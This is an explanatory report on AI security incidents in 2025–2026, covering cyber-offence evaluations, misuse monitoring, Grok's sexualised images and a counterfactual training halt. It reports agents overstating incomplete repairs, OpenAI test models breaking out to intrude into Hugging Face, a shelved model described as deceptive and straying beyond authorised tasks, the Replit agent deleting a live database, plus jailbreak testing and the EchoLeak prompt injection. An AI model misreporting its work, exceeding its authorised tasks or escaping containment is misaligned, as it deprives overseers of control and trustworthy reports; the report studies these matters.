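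In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use a known flaw to crash a program or take control of it. Anthropic's announcement had described the two skills together. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

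The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of newly catalogued serious flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic's credits also let the partners search far more than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks its main advantages in this work are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, which save people time.

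Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that Mythos 5 partly lacks. As with the later Fable 5.1, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers requests that the classifiers flag. Fable 5's classifiers flag requests about biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity. They did so in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the flagged requests were harmless. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would let a user work as if the safeguards did not exist. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

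Three days after the release, Anthropic suspended both models because of a US export control directive. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government cited national security and barred foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using the models. GovCon Wire adds that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and that The Verge traced the order to concerns about jailbreaks. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, and Anthropic then invited outside researchers to report jailbreaks through a formal programme.

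### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The same skill that helps an attacker find a flaw can help the program's owner find it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. Royal Hansen, a Google security executive, told the congressional hearing that defenders far outnumber attackers and could use the same kind of automation to repair software. Defenders can also check a program before they release it, before outsiders have had a chance to attack it.

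Finding a flaw is only the first step. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, compared how well AI agents exploit flaws with how well they repair them. Published flaws and their solutions may be in the models' training data, so the team used five software environments whose particular flaws had no public solution. Four involved flaws the team had investigated, some of them still unrepaired, and the fifth was a variant the team had built.

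In each environment, an agent had up to three hours either to produce a working attack or to repair the underlying flaw. Fixed programs, not AI judges, scored the results from 0 to 1. A repair had to stop the attack and leave the software working. Repair scores were higher in two environments and attack scores in three. The differences between systems were larger:

| System | Attack score | Repair score |
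|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.600 | 0.217 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.593 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.533 | 0.000 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.519 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, an access programme for security work | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.044 | 0.217 |

All four systems that were good at attacking were much worse at repair. The other three did better at repair than at attacking, mainly because their attack scores were so low.

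A larger comparison tested models on 209 flaws that were already public. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 161 attacks and 175 repairs, while the newer GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, a gain of 40 attacks but only three repairs. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 167 attacks and 120 repairs. One pair of OpenAI models does not establish a trend, but the result suggests that each advance may not help attackers and defenders equally.

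Repair is harder partly because a defender has to block every method of attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 periods of defensive work in which the original attack no longer worked. In 92 of them (about 18 per cent), another attack worked. Some of these periods involved unfinished repairs. In a separate contest, attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. This overstates the defenders' weakness, because the attacker could read the repair and also won if the repair broke the program.

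Agents also overstated their repairs. In 9 of 12 cases from the nonpublic environments in which an agent claimed a complete repair, the agent received less than full marks. The spies who used Claude had a similar problem with false passwords, but those fail as soon as someone tries them, while a false claim of repair may go unnoticed until somebody attacks.

The nonpublic sample is small, and the team chose software it knew well. Attack and repair were also judged by different standards, so a gap between their scores does not directly measure a difference in ability. Repair scored higher in two further sets of cryptographic tasks. The balance between attack and repair seems to depend heavily on the type of flaw.

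A repair protects nobody until people install it. Michael Coates, an investor in security companies, cited figures from a 2025 Verizon report at the congressional hearing. Organisations had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of known flaws in the devices at the edge of their networks, and the median time to do so was 32 days. For flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, the median time to mass exploitation was five days.

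### How providers counter misuse

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check each request with a classifier, but malicious requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Lee assumes a rate of one in 10,000 for planning purposes, which means 100 malicious requests in a million. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones would catch 99 of those 100, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless requests. Only about 1 per cent of its alerts would be correct. A company that blocks every flagged request will frustrate many honest customers, including security professionals, whose work often resembles an attack.

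Providers can also monitor accounts. A single suspicious prompt may come from a curious researcher, but the timing of requests or the number of refusals over a whole session may reveal more. Lee compares this with how payment networks detect card fraud. The provider can slow down a suspicious account, block its device or have a person investigate.

Providers can't easily measure how well such monitoring works, because they rarely learn whether each account was misused. Lee built an artificial set of user sessions, trained a detector on it and scored the detector on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.993 with the true labels but only 0.313 with the delayed and incomplete labels that a real safety team would have. The high score is weak evidence about real attackers, since the sessions were artificial. But the difference between the scores shows that a provider may be unable to tell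 a good detector from a bad one.

Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that extend over many requests, so customers of these models can't have zero data retention. It says it deletes almost all of the data afterwards and logs every time an employee looks at it. A thief who broke into the stored data could still find a month of prompts, much as the outsider who stole from Together AI found samples from June and July.

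Verified access makes safeguards less of an obstacle for legitimate defenders. In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers that let qualifying security professionals use its strongest models with fewer blocks. The company has to check applicants, and verified accounts need better protection than ordinary ones because they are valuable to thieves.

Bans are useful mainly if the provider can recognise the same people when they return under another name. When providers share what they find, as Anthropic did with indicators from the espionage campaign, other AI developers can look for the same group among their own customers.

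### Models that anyone can download

Most of these controls work only when the model runs on the provider's servers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it privately, and the developer cannot inspect their prompts, ban their accounts or recall the copies. A company that hosts a downloadable model can still monitor its customers, but an attacker can avoid such companies. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which the person running it can try to undo with further training.

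Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, can also carry abilities from a monitored model to a downloadable one. Lee cites Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude for distillation. Fable 5's classifiers therefore also screen for it.

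Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she was surprised that a Chinese state group had used Claude, since it could have built something private and avoided detection. She suspected that the group wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code was better than anything the group could run privately in 2025. If so, such groups will have less reason to use monitored services as downloadable models improve. In Heldt and colleagues' tests a year later, GLM-5.3, from a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, scored almost the same as Claude Opus 5 on attack.

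## Grok's sexualised images: misuse that depended on product choices

From late December 2025, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. This was some of the most widespread misuse that winter, and it required a much less capable model than the earlier espionage campaign did. Grok's developer, xAI, owned X at the time, and both now belong to Elon Musk's company SpaceX.

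### From a public reply to four million images

Grok has its own account on X. A user could reply to someone's photograph, mention the account and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Users had been asking it to undress women since at least May 2025. X then added a feature that made editing easier. JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X* reports that the feature let users enter a prompt under any photo, and Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* dates the feature's launch to 29 December.

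The surge began two days later, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The earlier period includes the feature's first two days, so the publicity probably mattered as well as the feature.

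X restricted the tool in stages, and each stage left other ways to make the images.

| Date (2026) | Restriction | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January | Only paying subscribers can get images from Grok's public account | Anyone can still use the editing feature on X and the separate Grok app and website |
| 14 January | The account stops editing real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X blocks such images in places where they are illegal | The app and website are unaffected |
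| 19 March | The image tool on the app and website becomes subscriber-only | Subscribers can still use it |

The January announcement was hard to follow because it set different rules for Grok's account and the Grok tab on X, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will Sort of Crack Down* points out. The Shortcut's *Grok will no longer make people wear bikinis when prompted* quotes the part about blocking the images in places where they were illegal, which applied to both. Where the images were legal, the tab therefore seems to have had looser rules than the account.

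X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. A spokesperson quoted in TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* said the company removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with governments. X also said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Neither company answered the New York Times's questions.

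Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. He also blamed lapses on "adversarial hacking", according to Huo, a reporter for the US broadcaster NPR. He had challenged users to break Grok's image moderation, and several quickly did. But hacking can't explain most of the images, because a plain request to put a woman in a bikini was often enough.

### How many images

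The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from those Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It used AI to help classify them, then scaled up:

estimated total = share of the sample × all images posted

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 images, or 65 per cent of its sample, as sexualised. Of these, 101, or 0.5 per cent of the sample, were classed as likely to show children. Applying these shares to about 4.6 million images gives roughly 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 likely to show children.

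The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The larger estimate has a sampling error of only about 1 per cent, but it depends heavily on the definition. CCDH counted images of anyone in a sexual position or in revealing clothing, including swimwear. Because this definition is so broad, the 23,000 images would not necessarily all be illegal, and they don't directly contradict Musk's statement about nudity. CCDH also didn't assess consent, as Particle News' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, so the total may include pictures that users edited of themselves.

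Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. CCDH is therefore not a neutral party, so an independent estimate is useful. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One model looked for women and the other judged whether the image was sexual. The researchers then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

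The New York Times left out men, but that explains only part of the gap between its 41 per cent and CCDH's 65 per cent. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics collected about 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. Bouchaud's report for the group, *Grok Unleashed*, found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of them, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Taking 81 per cent of CCDH's figure gives about 53 per cent, which is still above 41 per cent, so the New York Times probably also used a stricter test of what was sexual.

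Bouchaud's figure for young people and CCDH's measure different things. Bouchaud's 2 per cent, which is four times CCDH's figure, covers everyone who appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing.

The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day in early January (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026)). That is about 160,000 a day, close to the New York Times's average of 200,000. These counts all indicate that Grok posted well over a hundred thousand such images a day, but they don't establish how many people the images harmed. They also exclude images that users made privately in the app or on the website.

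### What the connection to X added

Apps that undress people in photographs are older than Grok. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates them to about 2019. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues. Video and image counts aren't directly comparable, because a video takes more work to make, but the forum took years to build its collection.

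On X, the photographs, the tool and the audience were in one place, whereas someone using an older tool had to find it, upload a photograph and then distribute the result. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, told the New York Times that earlier tools lacked Grok's distribution, ease of use and integration into a large platform.

Removing Grok's feature would not have removed the older tools for making such images. Marsh, writing for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Sexualized images on X*, says the problem on X goes well beyond Grok and quotes a post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. Some users whom Grok refused may have gone elsewhere, but many people who joined a public craze by typing one sentence would probably not have looked for a specialist site.

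### The decisions that made it easy

The companies' most direct control was over which requests Grok refused. xAI had marketed the chatbot as less restricted than its rivals, and in August 2025 it added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content. After the January changes, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis. X described the change as "technological measures", not as a new model. The companies could therefore have blocked the most common request all along, or at least were able to within two weeks of the surge.

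The new rule was narrow, however, and Grok still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A ban on changing any real person's clothes would have been harder to get around, but it would have stopped people from trying out an outfit on their own photograph. A product could allow that use by first checking that the photograph shows the account holder, but it would have to collect more personal data.

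Public posting also increased the harm, because people who had not asked for the images could see them and learn how to make their own. Some women found the images on X and demanded that Grok delete them. If Grok had sent its pictures only to the person who asked, that person would have had to post them under their own name or username to make them public. However, public posting let researchers estimate the number of images on X, whereas they can't take a random sample of what people make privately in the app.

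X was also slow to remove images. On 15 January, a week after CCDH's sampling period ended, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the sample were still on the site. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that some images remained available by direct link after X had removed the posts. This is poor performance for such material, but the count doesn't measure how fast X handles reports, because users may not have reported every image.

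Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly almost as soon as Grok's account required a subscription. Requiring payment may deter casual users and make abusers easier to identify, but it doesn't give the person in the photograph any say over whether it is altered.

Little preparation went into these choices. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites reporting on internal documents that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She also examined the three annual risk reports that X has produced under European law. X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of them, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely enough related to it.

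### Where the cases stand

Governments could act fastest by blocking the product, while formal investigations have taken far longer. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked it in January, and each restored access within about three weeks.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a case against X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and protect users from it. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ofcom then announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using their own accounts. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the case is still open, with no findings on the Grok images.

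In that update, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that some accounts without age checks could access pornography on X under specific conditions. This problem was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

**European Union.** The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a case on 26 January. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether it submitted a risk report before launching them. It had not reached a decision by early December 2026. An earlier €120 million fine against X, in December 2025, was for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and restricting researchers' access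 to data, according to the Commission's explanation, which IT-Online reproduces.

Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online sexual abuse, won an urgent court order in Amsterdam on 26 March. According to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*, the case depended on whether the companies behind X and Grok had made it impossible to produce sexual abuse images. The court doubted that their measures worked. It banned undressing Dutch residents in images without their explicit consent, banned child sexual abuse material, and barred X from offering Grok on its platform while violations continue.

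The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argues that the order applies worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes the ban as protecting Dutch residents, but in practice a company that can't identify them would have to apply it to everyone.

Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that X Corp. and xAI had broken the federal privacy law for businesses. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) concludes that the companies launched Grok's image tool without proper safeguards. The commissioner recommended suspending the tool until safeguards were in place (Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). xAI accepted some recommendations,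 but BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that the commissioner considered the violation ongoing. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, takes the finding to mean that developers may be accountable for misuse they could have foreseen.

In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation in January, and three teenagers and the city of Baltimore sued xAI in March. Users may also face prosecution. Irish police had 244 investigations linked to Grok by early March, and about half concerned child sexual abuse material.

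Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned "nudification" systems and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the version provisionally agreed in May covers products built to generate such content and products sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

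Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the existing one. The ban seems to fill a gap, though. The Commission's case concerns Grok's functions on X, while the ban can also apply to a separate app that shows its pictures only to the user. But the ban took effect eleven months after the surge, so the case over the January images still depends on the Digital Services Act.

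## What a limit on training would have changed in each case

People were using AI to undress others in photographs years before Grok, so a halt on training larger language models probably wouldn't have prevented that abuse. It might well have stopped the espionage campaign that relied on Claude Code, however. Comparing the cases fairly requires specifying a single halt and asking the same questions about each case.

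This section assumes that after March 2023 no developer anywhere trained a model more capable than GPT-4, by any method. Existing models would have stayed in service, and companies could have built any product on them. This limit is much stricter than the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter. That pause would have ended in autumn 2023, before any of the incidents compared here, so it could at most have delayed them. If every later model had arrived six months late, the spies might have started in March 2026 instead of September 2025. A ceiling on training compute would also have been weaker than the limit assumed here, because developers could have kept improving models beneath it with better algorithms.

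In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face and reached some internal datasets and credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Capable models and weak infrastructure together made the intrusion possible.

| Case | What failed | Attacker? | Capability the harm required | Effect of the halt (reasoning) | What would have prevented it |
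|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts stolen at three inference providers | Security of the providers' servers | Yes | None | Left alone | Better-protected servers |
| Prompts or links kept by marketplace sellers and MiniMax | Promises about retention | Some sellers | None | Left alone | Avoiding resellers, and testing providers with canaries |
| 302.ai's open files | Storage settings | None known | None | Left alone | Blocking public access across the account |
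| LiteLLM gateway flaw, April 2026 | The check on access keys | Yes | None | Left alone, though attacks might have come later | Fast patching, or keeping the gateway off the internet |
| Malicious LiteLLM releases, March 2026 | Protection of publishing credentials | Yes | None | Left alone | A pinned scanner and isolated build stages |
| Malicious LiteLLM release, October 2026 | An exposed key and an overpowered token | Yes | Agents able to propose code changes | Perhaps prevented | Cancelling the key |
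| EchoLeak | The model's handling of email, and the display of answers | Researchers only, as far as anyone knows | About GPT-4's level | Left alone | Displaying answers without contacting outside addresses |
| Replit deletion | Separation of test and live data | No | Agents able to build software with little help | Probably made less likely | Separate databases |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Safeguards against misuse | Yes | High | Prevented in this form | Detecting the misuse before the first break-in |
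| Grok's sexualised images | Refusal rules and public posting | Users who misused it | Low | Left alone | Refusing to undress real people |
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI's containment and Hugging Face's infrastructure | No human attacker | High | Prevented | Tighter isolation of tests, or stronger servers |

The answers in the column on the halt are counterfactual, so nobody can check them by observation, and each rests on assumptions that a reader might reject.

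### Failures that needed no better model

The thieves at the inference providers copied traffic and tried the keys they found in it. Moore could have planted the same keys in prompts to a model from 2022. 302.ai's storage would have been just as open if a weaker model had written the chats in it. Microsoft's AI team had made a similar mistake by 2023, the year GPT-4 came out.

If the training of larger models had been halted, customers would probably have sent fewer prompts and uploaded fewer files, because weaker models are useful for fewer tasks. Each breach could therefore have affected fewer people, although the servers would have been no harder to enter.

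The March attackers used a compromised scanner and a stolen password against LiteLLM, a method that would have worked with or without a limit on training. A limit might have made the library less popular, though, because part of its appeal is that developers can switch providers easily, which matters less if the models rarely change. In the April attack, Clark suspected that a model helped the attacker study LiteLLM's code. If it did, a halt in training might have given customers more time to install the fix, but it would not have removed the flaw.

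EchoLeak needed a model that could summarise mail and would sometimes follow instructions planted in it. GPT-4 met both conditions, so limiting training to GPT-4's level would not have prevented EchoLeak if Microsoft had still connected an assistant to employees' mailboxes. The effect on Shadowleak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, is less clear. Shadowleak depended on an agent that could search and browse for a long time, and OpenAI might not have released one based on GPT-4.

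The answer for Grok is based on a halt that covered only language models. If the halt had also covered image models, they would have stayed at their 2023 quality, and the pictures might have been less convincing. Grok would still have posted them publicly, so this would have helped the women in them very little.

### Cases where capability mattered

Anthropic said that the features the spies relied on had been missing or immature a year earlier, so a model of GPT-4's level could hardly have done the same work. "Prevented in this form" holds only if no government had secretly trained a better model. Even then, the spies could have attacked some of the same organisations by hand, as intelligence services did before 2023. If one operator with Claude did the work of ten people, as Graham estimated, the same staff working by hand might have managed about three of the 30 targets.

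The Hugging Face intrusion also depended on models that could carry out a long series of technical steps. Without such models, the weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems would have remained, and a skilled person might have found them later.

Accidents are harder to judge because a halt affects them in two opposite ways:

expected accidents = tasks given to agents × chance of harm per task

People give fewer tasks to a weak agent, but it may make more mistakes in each one. Suppose a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks a year and one in 1,000 ends in harm, for a total of ten accidents. With weaker models, the rate might be one in 250. The company would then have four accidents if it gave them 1,000 tasks, but 20 if it gave them 5,000. A limit on training reduces accidents only if use falls by a larger factor than the error rate rises.

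In Wang and colleagues' experiments, some incidents recurred only with older or weaker models, which is some evidence that weaker models make more mistakes. The answer for Replit therefore assumes that far fewer people would have let a GPT-4-level agent build an app with access to live data. That seems likely because people adopted such agents after the agents improved, but nobody has measured how much of that adoption would have happened without the improvement.

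A training limit that ruled out GPT-4 might also have prevented the LiteLLM incident in October, because the company might never have built its experimental agent system. But a company that leaves an exposed key active for months could lose a powerful token another way.

### How well the 2023 argument holds up

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in AI Snake Oil that a pause would leave existing security risks in place, and this holds for seven of the eleven cases. They were less accurate about how the harm would happen. They expected attacks through cleverly worded prompts, but only EchoLeak among the seven fits that description. In most of the others, attackers or careless owners caused harm without the model having to do anything wrong. The cases of open storage, poisoned releases and logged prompts therefore support their conclusion more strongly than the argument they made at the time.

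Their argument was weaker where it separated the risks of larger models from the risks of applications. They expected new dangers to come mainly from the thousands of products developers were building, and many did. But companies built coding agents and gave them passwords because the models had become good enough to be useful. Better models led to riskier applications, even when the failure came from something ordinary, such as a shared database.

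### What a halt might have gained

Three years with the same models would have given engineers time to repair existing products, as supporters of a pause can argue, but time alone doesn't ensure repairs. New models had little to do with the delays in these cases. LiteLLM knew about its exposed key, the owners of open storage could have changed a setting in minutes, and organisations often take weeks to install fixes that are already available.

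Extra time would have helped more with prompt injection. Each new model can change which attacks work, and newer models do not always resist attacks better. If the model had stayed the same, testers could have studied its weaknesses for years and designed products around them. Attackers would have had the same time to study them, so the benefit would have depended on engineers limiting what a successful attack could reach.

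A halt might also have slowed adoption, so that fewer companies trusted agents with production systems and attackers had fewer confidential prompts to steal. But developers who can't sell a better model may compete by connecting the existing one to more services. Chatbots and email assistants could have spread quickly with GPT-4 alone, so a halt seems more likely to have slowed the adoption of coding agents than of office assistants.

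The cases best support the reply that attackers would have been less capable. The spies and the operator who broke into Mexican government bodies both used commercial products, which a halt would have kept at their 2023 level. A halt would have done very little to weaken attackers who steal keys from an open server.

### What it would have left in place or cost

The institute conceded that deployed products would stay in service during a pause, so a pause alone is not enough. It could still help, since a government could stop large training runs and require better protection of prompts in the same year. Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that the two measures compete for political attention. The incidents can't be used to test that claim, because it is about how politicians behave.

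Attackers also keep the models they already have, so the date of a halt matters a great deal. A halt in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4 and much weaker downloadable models. A halt now, in December 2026, would leave them with systems such as GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Claude Opus 5 in Heldt and colleagues' tests of attacks. It could prevent further gains from training, but attackers could still do more with the same model by improving the software around it, which Klein described as the hardest part of the espionage campaign.

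A limit on training would also have denied defenders better tools. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws. After its July intrusion, Hugging Face used agents based on language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when the work would usually have taken days. Another model-based system had helped detect the intrusion. But without more capable models, Hugging Face would not have faced that attacker, so the tools defenders would have lost have to be weighed against the abilities attackers would have lost. Heldt and colleagues' comparison of two OpenAI models suggests that attackers may sometimes gain more from an advance than defenders do.

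Restricted access to models can hinder defenders even without a limit on training. Hugging Face first sent its attack records to leading models run by their developers, but the safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from going to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, though it doesn't regard the episode as an argument against safety measures. The Record reports that OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters.

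### Limits on training and limits on release

A limit on training prevents a developer from making a model, while a limit on release lets the developer make and test it but not sell or publish it. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

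An agent that exceeds its task can delete a customer's database, so OpenAI's decision may have prevented accidents like Replit's. OpenAI could make that decision only because it had already trained the model. A limit on training takes effect before anyone can test the finished system, so it stops well-behaved models along with badly behaved ones. But it also removes risks that exist before release. OpenAI's models, at least one of them still unreleased, broke into Hugging Face during testing, so keeping them from customers would not have prevented the break-in. Thieves or dishonest employees could also steal an unreleased model.

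Either kind of limit could have stopped the espionage campaign if it had kept models as capable as the one in Claude Code away from unknown customers. Anthropic later took a middle course by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Neither kind of limit would have closed 302.ai's storage or cancelled LiteLLM's key.

A limit on release is also easier to adjust for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for about three weeks. Publishing a model's weights is effectively permanent, so the decision whether to publish them is the last chance to prevent misuse. The weakness of a release limit for a hosted product is that the developer decides whether the product is ready. OpenAI applied its own standards to GPT-6.1 Astra while under commercial pressure to release something. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out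 in November (Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, November 2026), so customers waited only weeks longer than planned.

### How 272 experts ranked AI system security

The number of cases that a halt would not have changed is a poor guide to how much harm it would have prevented. To estimate that harm, policymakers rely partly on expert judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

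Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. In the data published by MIT FutureTech, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was between 2025 and 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Experts did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

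| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
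| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

AI system security, which covers exploitable weaknesses in AI systems, development tools and hardware, is not among these five. It is also not among the five risks that experts gave a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe even with precautions, or the five they most often chose as a top concern. They still gave every risk, including this one, at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe with precautions.

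One expert explained how a risk can be common without ranking at the top. This expert expected frequent "substantial" security incidents and some severe ones. On the study's scale, a substantial incident causes up to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. The expert thought a catastrophe was unlikely but possible, for instance through a widely used component. Better safeguards would make the worst outcomes rarer, in this expert's view, but substantial incidents would stay common because more people would be using AI. Another expert thought the vulnerability was in the system around the model and that companies deploying AI should be responsible for managing it. Most of the cases in the comparison fit that view.

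Harm from deployed products falls under several of the study's categories, one of them among the most severe, so a lower rank for AI system security does not mean a low rank for deployed products. By the study's definitions, the espionage campaign belongs under cyberattacks, and Grok's images belong under fraud and targeted manipulation, which includes humiliating or sexual imagery. Stolen chats also count as loss of privacy, and the Replit deletion fits best under lack of robustness.

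The percentages are also uncertain in ways that the intervals don't capture. Saeri and colleagues note that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. The severity scale also gives the same rating, "severe", to a privacy breach affecting more than a million people and an event that kills hundreds of thousands. The exposure of messages from Chat & Ask AI's 25 million users could qualify.

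News coverage can make the results sound more specific than they are. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a 20 per cent risk that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do enough harm to kill millions of people. But an expert who expected a $100 billion financial loss and no deaths would also have assigned points to the "catastrophic" category.

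MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that most established frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. That chance works out to about 2.1 per cent a year if the risk is constant. The study doesn't establish which action to take, because its experts weren't asked to compare a halt on training with other measures.

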